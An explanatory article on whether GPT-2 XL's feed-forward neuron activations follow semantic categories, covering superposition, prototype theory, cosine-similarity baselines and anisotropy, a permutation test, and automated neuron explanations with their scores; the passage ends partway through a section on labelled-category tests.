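# Whether the activations of transformer feed-forward neurons follow semantic categories, and how this is measured

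## Feed-forward neurons, activations and semantic categories

Language models such as GPT-2 are neural networks that predict what comes next in a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and feed-forward processing, which handles each position separately. The feed-forward part consists of thousands of small units called neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation, at every position. Some neurons have high activations on words with an obvious common theme, so researchers have asked whether a neuron represents a category of meaning, and whether the size of its activation shows how well a word fits that category. If it does, two words with nearly the same activation on a neuron should also be close in meaning. Whether they are depends partly on what the neuron computes and partly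 on how one defines a category. The literature also uses "similar activations" in several senses that are easy to confuse.

### From text to activations

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The model is old and, with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), small by the standards of 2026, but it is convenient to study because OpenAI published data on the activations of all its neurons in 2023.

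A fixed procedure splits the text into tokens, the units the model works on. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Frequent strings of characters have their own token, often with the preceding space attached, while rarer words are split into several tokens. For example, " Library" is a token, and so are the word fragments " kinderg" and " cogn". A category of tokens is therefore never quite a category of words, and some tokens have no clear meaning without the next one.

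Before the first layer, the model looks up each token's input embedding, a vector of 1,600 numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. In each of the 48 layers, the attention block adds information from earlier positions to this vector, and the feed-forward block then adds the combined output of its neurons. Because attention comes first, even the first feed-forward block receives a different vector for " bank" depending on whether " river" or " savings" came before it.

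A single neuron computes

a = f(w · x + b)

where x is the vector that arrives at the neuron (after a step that brings its numbers to a standard scale) and w is a list of 1,600 weights that belong to this neuron alone. The dot product w · x multiplies each number in x by the weight in the same place and adds up the results. The bias b, one more learned number, shifts the total up or down. The function f is nonlinear. In GPT-2 XL it is the GeLU, which leaves large positive totals almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing, with a shallow dip below zero in between.

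A neuron with three input dimensions instead of 1,600 might have weights w = (1, 0.5, −1) and bias b = 0.2. For the input (2, −1, 0.5), the dot product is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, the bias brings the total to 1.2, and the GeLU turns that into an activation of 1.06. The input (0, 2, 0) gives the same dot product and activation, although the two inputs point more than 90 degrees apart. As with other neurons of this kind, the activation depends on x only through one weighted sum, so any change to x that keeps the sum the same also keeps the activation the same.

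In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) write the feed-forward block as FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V, leaving out the biases. Each row of K holds the weights w of one neuron. The matching row of V holds a second vector, which the neuron's activation multiplies. The block sums these multiplied vectors, and a residual connection, which carries x past the block unchanged, adds the sum to x. An activation thus sets how much one fixed vector contributes to the result. Many neurons usually contribute at once, since a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer of the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined.

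Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers has 6,400 feed-forward neurons, four times the length of the vectors they receive. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* released automatically written descriptions for all 307,200 of these neurons. Each neuron has 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights, so together they account for about 983 million parameters, nearly two-thirds of the model.

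Because x carries context, a neuron's activation for a token varies from one context to another. Studies that want one number per token take the mean over many contexts, which can hide this variation. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, mention a GPT-2 XL neuron that activates on "together" only when "get" comes before it. That neuron's mean activation for "together" depends on how often the sampled texts contain "get together".

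### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated inputs. Its example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a subtle visual property, Olah and colleagues looked at images optimized to excite the neuron. They found whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. In language models, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context. People decide which inputs count as unrelated, however, and OpenAI allows that a puzzling neuron could represent a single concept for which people have no word. A comment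 on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a unit that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so an observer who had never studied thermodynamics would count two concepts.

Superposition is the leading explanation of why polysemantic neurons exist. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a feature, roughly a property of the input that the network keeps track of, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these to store more features than it has neurons, but the features then interfere, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm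 if features are sparse, meaning seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest; at 80 percent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions; at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. With more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks, and polysemantic neurons could have other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three: features that are fewer than the neurons but lie across several of them, features that no direction represents, and memorized codes without any features.

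### Categories, members and prototypes

In the traditional account, a category is defined by a set of properties, and its members are the things that have those properties. Triangles fit this account perfectly, because any figure with three straight sides is a triangle and all triangles belong to the category equally.

In most everyday categories, by contrast, some members seem to be better examples than others. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1973), in *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories*, argued that members differ in how closely they resemble the category's focal examples. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had people list the attributes of items with known typicality ratings, and found that the attributes of typical members recur most widely among the other members. Membership itself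 becomes uncertain at the edges of a category. In an experiment that *Natural categories* (1978) reports, thirty students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions. Membership of this kind is a matter of degree, measured from a prototype, which is the category's ideal or average case.

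Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, takes a prototype concept to need three things: a representation of the class, a measure of an item's similarity to it, and a threshold for membership. Reading neurons as categories is appealing because the formula for a neuron has similar parts. The weights w could serve as the representation, the dot product as the measure of similarity, and the bias together with f as a soft threshold. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron in nearly these terms, as something that fires more the better a stimulus matches a template. The parallel is loose, because a template of weights may match several unrelated things, as polysemantic neurons show, but it's a reasonable place to start.

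In prototype theory, two items can be equally good members of a category without resembling each other. *Neuropsychology of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) gives a schematic example in which the prototype has properties 1, 2, 3 and 4, one item has 1, 2, 5 and 6, and another has 3, 4, 7 and 8. Each item shares half the prototype's properties, so both belong to the same degree, but they have no properties in common. Even a neuron that worked exactly like a prototype category could therefore give equal activations to dissimilar tokens. Equal membership guarantees that two items are alike only near the top of the scale, where each must share almost all of the prototype's properties.

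Whether similarity can explain categories is an old dispute. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that "similar" means little until someone specifies the respects in which things are compared, and that those respects, rather than similarity, then provide all the explanation. Hampton recounts experiments by the psychologist Lance Rips whose results should not occur if category membership simply rose with similarity. In one, people imagined a disc midway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they had seen. They judged it about equally similar to both, but more likely to be a pizza. In another, people read about a birdlike creature that an environmental accident turned into something like an insect. They judged it more similar to an insect, but marginally more likely to be a bird.

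Goldstone (1994), in *The role of similarity in categorization*, grants that the objections have merit but still holds that similarity gives at least a partial account of many categories. *Respects for Similarity* answers Goodman that the process of comparing two things itself fixes the respects in systematic ways, so the notion of similarity is less empty than he thought. Hampton replies to the pizza case that pizzas vary in size far more than coins, and that anyone who has seen both will have learned a looser threshold for pizzas. He also reran the creature experiment with Zachary Estes. The split between typicality and membership disappeared when each person answered only one of the two questions and returned when the same person had to answer both, which suggests that the format of Rips's questionnaire produced a good part of it. Hampton concedes that triangles and improvised categories,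 such as things to take on a camping trip, do not rest on similarity in any interesting sense. Similarity seems to organize many categories, but one can't assume that it organizes a category whose nature is still unknown, such as a neuron's category, if it has one.

Pichat and colleagues study the same dispute in GPT-2 XL. They use a token's mean activation in a neuron as a measure of its degree of membership in the neuron's category, and the cosine similarity of two tokens' input embeddings (how nearly the two vectors point the same way) as a measure of the tokens' similarity. They then test whether membership and similarity are related among the 100 tokens with the highest mean activation (the core tokens) in each of the 12,800 neurons of the first two layers. Treating mean activation as category membership is a large assumption, because every neuron ranks all tokens by mean activation,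 whether or not that ranking reflects membership in any category.

### Three meanings of "activation similarity"

A table can show the mean activation of each neuron in one layer of GPT-2 XL on each token, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. Here is a corner of such a table, with invented numbers.

| Token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
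| penguin | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Tuesday | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| January | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Comparing two cells in the same column shows activation proximity, which is how close one neuron's activations are for two tokens. In neuron A, "robin" and "Tuesday" are as close as possible, while "penguin" is far from "robin".

Comparing two whole columns also shows whether two neurons respond alike across many inputs. The columns for neurons B and C have a correlation of −0.82, so these neurons respond to nearly opposite things. Such comparisons can sort neurons into groups, but they do not show whether any group has a meaning, and they do not directly compare tokens.

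Another method is to compare two whole rows, which shows whether two tokens evoke similar patterns across the layer. The row for "robin" has a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the row for "penguin", but only 0.59 with the row for "Tuesday". Neuron A alone gave the opposite result because it is polysemantic, with high activations on both a bird and a day of the week. The activations of the other two neurons distinguish the two tokens.

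The claim that a neuron's activations are degrees of membership in a category of meaning concerns cells within a column, so if it is true, activation proximity must correspond to closeness in meaning. Evidence about rows cannot establish this, because a row contains far more information than a single cell. A row in GPT-2 XL records 6,400 different weighted sums of a vector with 1,600 numbers and can preserve most of what distinguishes one input from another, whereas a cell records only one sum. A layer could therefore keep related tokens close together even if hardly any of its neurons did. Likewise, finding no connection between meaning and activation proximity in single neurons would not rule out a close connection between meaning and the patterns across whole layers.

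## How similarity of meaning is measured, and what distorts it

Testing whether tokens with similar activations have similar meanings requires a numerical measure of similarity of meaning. Researchers usually get this measure from embeddings. They usually justify this by the distributional hypothesis, generally credited to the linguist J. R. Firth, that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. For example, someone who reads "she poured the rooibos" and "rooibos has less caffeine than coffee" can guess that rooibos is a drink without seeing a definition.

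Older embedding methods such as skip-gram and GloVe apply the hypothesis almost literally. Ethayarajh (2019) points out in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that both in effect compress a large table of how often each word occurs near every other word, so words with similar rows get similar vectors.

GPT-2 learns similar vectors for tokens with similar meanings by predicting the next token. It uses the same embeddings to represent the tokens it reads and to score candidates for the next token. The score of token i is the dot product e_i · h, where e_i is the token's embedding and h is the vector that the last layer computes from the preceding text. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) gives the gradients. In its simplest form, a training step moves the embedding of the token that actually came next towards h. It moves every other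 embedding away from h, in proportion to the probability the model had given that token. "Tea" and "coffee" follow similar texts, so training moves their embeddings towards similar vectors.

Strictly, this measures which words can replace each other, which only roughly matches similarity of meaning. For example, "hot" and "cold" fit into nearly identical sentences but have opposite meanings.

### Cosine similarity and the chance baseline

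The standard way to compare two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their dot product is 9 and each vector has length √10, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9, which suggests that the tokens are near-synonyms. But if every token in the vocabulary has 3 as its first coordinate, that coordinate doesn't help distinguish their meanings. Subtracting the shared component (3, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

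Real embeddings have shared components of this kind. Vectors that favour some directions over others are called anisotropic. Anisotropy is commonly measured as the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs, which also serves as the chance baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0.99, these vectors differ more from each other than those of unrelated words do, even though 0.95 on its own suggests that the word has nearly the same representation everywhere. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the baseline from each measurement.

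The baseline has to be measured, because theory predicts too low a value. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives that if vectors pointed in random directions in m dimensions, their cosines would have mean 0 and variance 1/m. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that gives a standard deviation of 0.036, so hardly any pair should exceed 0.11, but the average pair does. *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* (Nanda, 2023) compares the input embeddings of 5,000 random vocabulary tokens in GPT-2 small and in GPT-Neo, a model of similar size. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) instead draws 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles, and *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) runs single tokens through external models that turn whole texts into vectors.

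| Vectors | Tokens from | Mean cosine of random pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, input embeddings | vocabulary | about 0.3 | *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* |
| GPT-2 small, before the first layer | Wikipedia text | 0.484 | Timkey and van Schijndel |
| GPT-2 small, last layer | Wikipedia text | 0.885 | Timkey and van Schijndel |
| GPT-Neo 125M, input embeddings | vocabulary | above 0.9 | *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* |
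| gte-small, external | vocabulary | 0.787 | *Sticking to the Mean* |
| jina-embeddings-v3, external | vocabulary | 0.505 | *Sticking to the Mean* |

A cosine similarity of 0.5 would be well above chance for GPT-2 small's input embeddings, about average for jina-embeddings-v3, and far below average for gte-small.

The first two rows differ although they concern the same model. One possible cause is that running text contains common tokens far more often than rare ones, whereas a draw from the vocabulary gives each token the same chance. Timkey and van Schijndel's vectors may also include the vector GPT-2 adds to mark a token's position. Whatever the causes, a baseline for a neuron's core tokens should use the same kind of vector and come from tokens that are about as frequent.

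None of these figures is for GPT-2 XL, and those for GPT-2 small may not apply to it. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) compared the output vectors of the four GPT-2 models on the sentence "Cambridge is a beautiful city." In the small and medium models, the cosines between tokens were above 0.90, while in the large and XL models the vectors were spread out evenly. Because this comparison used only one sentence and measured output vectors, it doesn't provide a baseline for XL's input embeddings. Nanda's post includes about ten lines of code that would compute one if the model's name were changed.

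The mean cosine of random pairs can also hide how the vectors are distributed. If half of all vectors pointed one way and half the opposite way, random pairs would average about 0, though each pair had a cosine of 1 or −1. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) warns of such cases. It also finds that GPT-2's input layer is more isotropic than those of BERT and RoBERTa, two other language models, whereas GPT-2's is the least isotropic of the three by mean cosine in Timkey and van Schijndel's figures. Reporting the whole distribution of random-pair cosines is safer than reporting only the mean.

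### Why embeddings share a direction

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) argued in *Too Much in Common* that embeddings drift together during training, rather than occupying a narrow cone, which had been the accepted view for some years. At each training step, all embeddings except that of the correct token move in the same direction, away from the hidden state h. Over many steps, they accumulate a common component.

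Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk think this explanation is incomplete. The small pushes away from h add up to exactly cancel the one push towards h, because the probabilities sum to 1, so plain gradient descent would never move the average embedding. But most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's updates by the typical size of its past gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the square of this size is proportional to a token's frequency, so Adam magnifies the updates of rare tokens relative to those of common ones. The pushes then no longer cancel, and the average embedding drifts away from zero.

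To test this, they trained GPT-2-style models of 125 to 760 million parameters with ordinary Adam and with a variant that rescales all embeddings equally. With ordinary Adam, the mean embedding vector was 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as a typical embedding. With the variant, it was at most 0.03 times as long. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) calls this the mean-norm ratio. If all vectors have the same length, the square of this ratio is the mean cosine of random pairs, which is the chance baseline. In the worked example, a shared component of length 3 in vectors of length √10 gives (3/√10)² = 0.9. Ratios of 0.63 to 0.82 correspond to baselines of roughly 0.4 to 0.67.

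The drift accompanied a large loss of quality. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared cosines with human ratings of how similar or related pairs of words are. The correlation was between 0.03 and 0.16 for the models trained with ordinary Adam and between 0.55 and 0.58 for the others. In larger models, with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, the gap shrank to about 0.53 against 0.66. Removing the drift can't fully explain the difference, because embeddings trained with plain gradient descent plus momentum drifted even less, yet matched human ratings no better than the variant's and mostly worse.

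Training does little to correct the drift at the output, because adding the same vector c to every embedding changes every token's score by the same amount, c · h, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise traces the drift to the output side. GPT-2's input embeddings drift too because the model uses the same vectors for input and output.

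Nanda draws the general lesson that cosine similarity depends on the zero point, which may have no meaning in the model. He usually subtracts the mean embedding before comparing vectors, but stresses that this isn't a universal rule. Recent work often does the same. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) centres its vectors because those of GPT-2 and Gemma-2 form a compact cloud far from zero. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) also centres its vectors, and found that among six recent models, GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the runner-up.

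Centring the vectors can change how pairs rank by cosine, whereas subtracting a baseline lowers every cosine by the same amount and keeps the order. The embeddings (6, 1, 0) and (6, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.97, higher than the 0.9 of the earlier pair, only because their shared component is larger. Centring on an average shared component would reduce this distortion but not fully remove it, because tokens differ in how much of the component they have.

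### Dominant dimensions, frequency and arbitrary scales

A cosine is a sum over dimensions, so each dimension's contribution can be calculated. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for four language models and found that a few "rogue" dimensions, often one to three, account for most of the cosine in the later layers. In GPT-2 small's last layer, a single dimension contributes 76 percent of the mean cosine. In the second-to-last layer of another model, XLNet, one dimension contributes more than 99 percent. These dimensions had little influence on what GPT-2 and XLNet predicted. They mostly tracked punctuation and position, so cosines in those layers reflect these features more than meaning.

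The input layer of GPT-2 small does not have this problem. Its three strongest dimensions contribute about 5 percent each, and after removing the top five, the cosines still account for 99.6 percent of the original variation. Studies that compare input embeddings therefore mainly have to deal with the shared component, while studies that compare vectors from later layers also have to deal with rogue dimensions. For later layers, Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It brought cosines closer to human similarity ratings in almost all layers of all four models.

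*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models, using sentence pairs with known similarity, to test whether any measure does better than cosine. The best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation by a negligible 0.001 in the ten models whose variance was spread across many dimensions, and by 0.055 in the nine whose variance was concentrated. Nearly all of the larger gain came from ranking the numbers within each vector and correlating the ranks, which keeps a few huge values from dominating the result. Removing the dominant directions largely erased the advantage. The evidence is about sentences, but the rank-based measure takes little effort to add as a check on tokens.

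Word frequency is harder to remove. *Kronecker Embeddings* cites a finding by Mu and Viswanath that the mean vector and the few strongest directions of word embeddings encode frequency rather than meaning, and Parupudi cites a result by Zhou and colleagues (2022) that cosine is unreliable for very frequent words. In the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with ordinary Adam, rarer tokens had longer vectors. If a neuron prefers rare tokens, its core tokens might have little in common besides frequency, and their cosine similarity could still be high.

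Parupudi also mentions an argument by Steck and colleagues (2024) that cosines are arbitrary in some linear models. For example, the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first number of every embedding by 3 and divide the first number of every h by 3, all the dot products e · h and all the predictions stay the same. But the two embeddings become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. If only dot products mattered, training could have produced either version. GPT-2's embeddings are more constrained because they also feed the first layer, where such a rescaling would change the computation. But good predictions alone still don't guarantee that the angles between embeddings mean anything, so comparisons with human ratings are needed.

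### Which space to measure in

Pichat and colleagues chose GPT-2 XL's own input embeddings to avoid judging one system by the distinctions another system makes. This is sensible, but the neurons of the first layers compute their activations partly from these embeddings, so some agreement between activations and cosines could arise from the shared input rather than from meaning. The embeddings also encode more than meaning, so two tokens may be close partly because they are spelled alike. According to *Mapping the semantic void*, a post on the geometry of embeddings in the GPT-J model, linear probes can identify a token's first letter from its embedding with 98 percent success.

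External embedding models avoid the overlap in inputs, and many of them learn from pairs of texts chosen for similar meaning. Pichat and colleagues repeated their measurements with three such models and found higher cosines with a narrower spread. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the models discriminate less well, perhaps because they divide words into tokens differently. A high average cosine between random tokens would produce much the same pattern. In gte-small, which belongs to the same family as one of the three models, random tokens have a mean cosine of 0.787 with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so a difference of 0.05 is large there, though it would be trivial in GPT-2. To compare spaces, one should convert each cosine into its rank among the cosines of random pairs in the same space.

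A third option is WordNet, a database in which people have grouped English words into sets of synonyms and linked these by relations such as "a robin is a kind of bird". The fewer links between two words, the closer their meanings are taken to be. Because WordNet was not built from GPT-2's vectors or word statistics, a match between its distances and activations would be harder to dismiss as an artifact of the measure. But it contains only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, not words like "of" or most word fragments, so it would suit a neuron for animals better than one for prepositions. Someone also has to decide which sense of a word like "bank" a token stands for. The links are uneven too, so a single link may separate near-synonyms in one branch and quite different things in another.

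### Fragments, spelling variants and lost contexts

Some tokens are fragments of words, which makes their meaning harder to compare. The fragment " kinderg" is almost always the start of "kindergarten", so GPT-2's own embedding for it can reflect the contexts of that word. But an external model receives a meaningless string, and WordNet has no entry for it. Other fragments, such as "ing", occur inside so many words that no embedding space gives them a useful position. Excluding fragments makes the remaining comparisons cleaner, but the result no longer covers everything the neuron responds to.

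Spelling variants create the opposite problem. GPT-2 treats " tobacco" and "Tobacco" as different tokens because of the space and capital letter. They mean the same thing, and their embeddings and activations are both likely to be close, so every such pair counts as evidence that activation follows meaning, when it may show only that the neuron recognizes a word in two spellings. How much this matters depends on which pairs a study compares. Suppose a neuron's 100 core tokens are 25 words in four spellings each. Only 150 of the 4,950 possible pairs, about 3 percent, then join two spellings of one word. But Pichat and colleagues compare only tokens next to each other in the activation ranking, which gives 99 pairs, and if the spellings of each word sit together in that ranking, 75 of the 99 join a word to itself. Real neurons will be less extreme, but it is still worth merging the variants,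 or at least reporting the results with and without them.

A single vector per token also merges all of a word's senses and uses. Ethayarajh took each word's vectors across many contexts and estimated how much of their variation one fixed vector could capture. After the correction for anisotropy, the average was below 5 percent in every layer of GPT-2 small and two other models. Timkey and van Schijndel partly dispute this account. They repeated some of Ethayarajh's other analyses without the five most dominant dimensions and found that a word's vectors in different contexts were consistently very similar in all layers. So a fixed vector may represent a word better than Ethayarajh's figure suggests, but it can't represent the difference between "together" in general and "together" after "get". An alternative is to standardize a token's vectors and average them over the same texts used to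 compute its mean activation.

### A direct test for one neuron

If a neuron's activations follow meaning, pairs of tokens with a small activation gap should be more similar than pairs with a large one. Checking only neighbours in the ranking can't show this, because it leaves out the pairs with large gaps. A better test uses all pairs:

1. Take the neuron's 100 core tokens, with spelling variants merged and the next tokens in the ranking filling the gaps, and note each token's mean activation.
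2. Subtract the vocabulary's mean embedding from each token's embedding, and compute the cosine similarity of all 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs.
3. For each pair, compute the activation gap, which is the absolute difference between the two mean activations.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the gaps and the cosines. If similar activations go with similar meanings, it will be negative.
5. Shuffle the 100 activations among the 100 tokens at random, recompute the gaps and the correlation, and repeat this 9,999 times.
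6. Count the shuffles whose correlation is at least as negative as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value, an estimate of how often chance alone would do as well.

Statisticians call this procedure a Mantel test. Suppose the activations for four tokens are 2.0 for "robin", 1.9 for "sparrow", 1.1 for "Tuesday" and 1.0 for "Monday".

| Pair | Activation gap | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
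| robin, sparrow | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Tuesday, Monday | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| sparrow, Tuesday | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| robin, Tuesday | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| sparrow, Monday | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| robin, Monday | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The rank correlation is strong, at −0.84, but chance would produce it one time in three. There are 24 ways to distribute four activations among four tokens, and 8 of them keep the birds together and the days together, which gives the same correlation.

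It is essential to shuffle the activations of tokens rather than the gaps of pairs, because each token appears in 99 pairs. One odd token therefore affects 99 cosines, and the 4,950 pairs contain far less information than 4,950 independent measurements would. In a standard significance test that ignored this, a correlation of −0.03 would count as significant. Testing many neurons also produces false positives. At a threshold of 5 percent, about 640 of the 12,800 neurons in GPT-2 XL's first two layers would pass by chance.

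Shuffling leaves the 100 tokens and their cosines unchanged, so a high baseline cosine cannot produce a significant result by itself. For the same reason, the test does not measure whether the core tokens are more alike than other tokens. A neuron whose core tokens were all birds, in no particular order of activation, would fail the test. Comparing the mean cosine of the core tokens with that of many random sets of 100 tokens of similar frequency can detect that kind of category.

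A significant correlation could also come from frequency or spelling, since shuffling breaks the link between activation and every property of a token, not only its meaning. To control for frequency, one can sort the core tokens into groups of similar frequency and shuffle activations only within each group. The shuffled versions then keep most of the effect of frequency, so the observed correlation must exceed theirs for some other reason. Repeating the test with WordNet distances instead of cosines similarly helps control for spelling, at least for tokens that are whole words.

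## The view that strong activation marks a category

The simplest interpretation of a neuron is that it detects some property of the text. On this view, its input weights match the property, its activation is high where the text has the property, and the inputs with the highest activations show what the property is. Geva and colleagues take this view, calling a neuron's input weights its key and treating each key as a detector for a pattern, or a small set of patterns, in the text so far.

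The view is that inputs with high activations belong to the category, and that inputs in the category have high activations. A neuron can meet one of these conditions without the other. If a neuron responded only to "robin" and "sparrow", it would activate strongly only for birds, but most birds would not activate it. If it responded to every animal, all birds would activate it, but so would dogs.

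Neither claim is about how the strong activations rank among themselves. A neuron could separate birds from everything else perfectly and still activate more strongly on "penguin" than on "robin". The view is therefore weaker than the idea that activations are degrees of membership.

### What people see in the strongest inputs

Geva and colleagues tested the view on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 of the model's 65,536, and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. (The sentence "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each neuron they kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, described each one, and labelled it shallow, such as a repeated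 phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 percent of the prefixes showed at least one of the patterns. A neuron in the first layer activated most strongly on prefixes ending in "substitutes", whatever the rest of the sentence was about. One in layer 6 responded to prefixes about the military that ended in "base" or "bases". One in layer 13 responded to unfinished time ranges, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows.

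Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common from layer 10 on. In a second experiment, on 1,600 neurons, Geva and colleagues removed the last token from strongly activating prefixes. This changed the activation less in the upper layers, as one would expect if neurons there respond to a topic rather than to the latest word.

This is good evidence that strong activations are not arbitrary, but the standard was lenient. Three of 25 prefixes were enough for a pattern, and the students had no random sets of prefixes to compare against. Geva and colleagues argue that a pattern would be unlikely to recur three times by chance. This argument is convincing for a phrase like "part of", but less so for a broad topic, since 25 random sentences from Wikipedia might well include three about sport or war. The students also saw only inputs with strong activations, so they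 couldn't tell whether other texts about television left the "television" neuron inactive. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also fits poorly with the idea that each neuron marks one category.

### Automatic descriptions and the explanation score

Annotation by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated it, with GPT-4 in place of the annotators and GPT-2 XL as the model under study. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) treats their method as the starting point for later work on describing neurons. For each neuron, it works as follows:

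1. Run a large collection of texts through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Take the excerpts with the highest activations and rescale the activations to run from 0 to 10. Show GPT-4 each token next to its number, and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give a language model the description and a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts, without the real activations. Have it predict the activation at each token. The prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each.
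4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

This correlation is the explanation score. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations and about 0 if they are unrelated. The random excerpts in step 3 lower the scores of vague descriptions. For example, "common English words" might fit all the top excerpts, but it would also lead to high predicted activations in texts where the neuron is inactive.

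OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or roughly one in 300. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average as 0.151. For a neuron with that score, the predictions account for only about 2 percent of the variation in activation. The technique also worked worse on larger models, and OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain.

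Some of the neurons that Pichat and colleagues list from this work seem to match ordinary categories. One activates strongly on words for moving the feet, such as "ran", "danced" and "tiptoed". But several others don't correspond to any set of words. One activates on "had" only in hypothetical contexts, another where a sequence breaks its pattern, as in "1, 2, 3, 5", and another where the next word is likely to be "from". Such a neuron may detect its property reliably, but a list of the tokens with the highest mean activations would reveal little about that property.

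Even a high explanation score doesn't show that the predictions rank the strong activations correctly. Suppose the neuron for foot movement is active on four of the ten tokens in an excerpt. The table compares the real activations with two invented sets of predictions.

| Token | Real activation | Equal predictions | Reversed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| walked | 8 | 10 | 6 |
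| kicked | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| hopped | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| six other tokens | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| **Score** | | **0.92** | **0.71** |

The equal predictions score 0.92 although they are identical for all four words. The reversed predictions put the four words in exactly the wrong order and still score 0.71, because most of the correlation comes from separating active tokens from inactive ones. So a score of 0.8 supports the view that strong activation marks a category, but does not show that a higher activation means a better member of that category.

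### Tests with labelled categories

Researchers can also start from a category, label a set of tokens as members or non-members, and check how well a neuron's activation separates the two groups. This method requires no written description.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 tokens are bird names, and we count a neuron as active when its activation exceeds 1. A confusion table then shows how many of the bird names, and how many of the other tokens, the neuron is active on.

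| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 40 | 10 |
| Not a bird | 60 | 890 |

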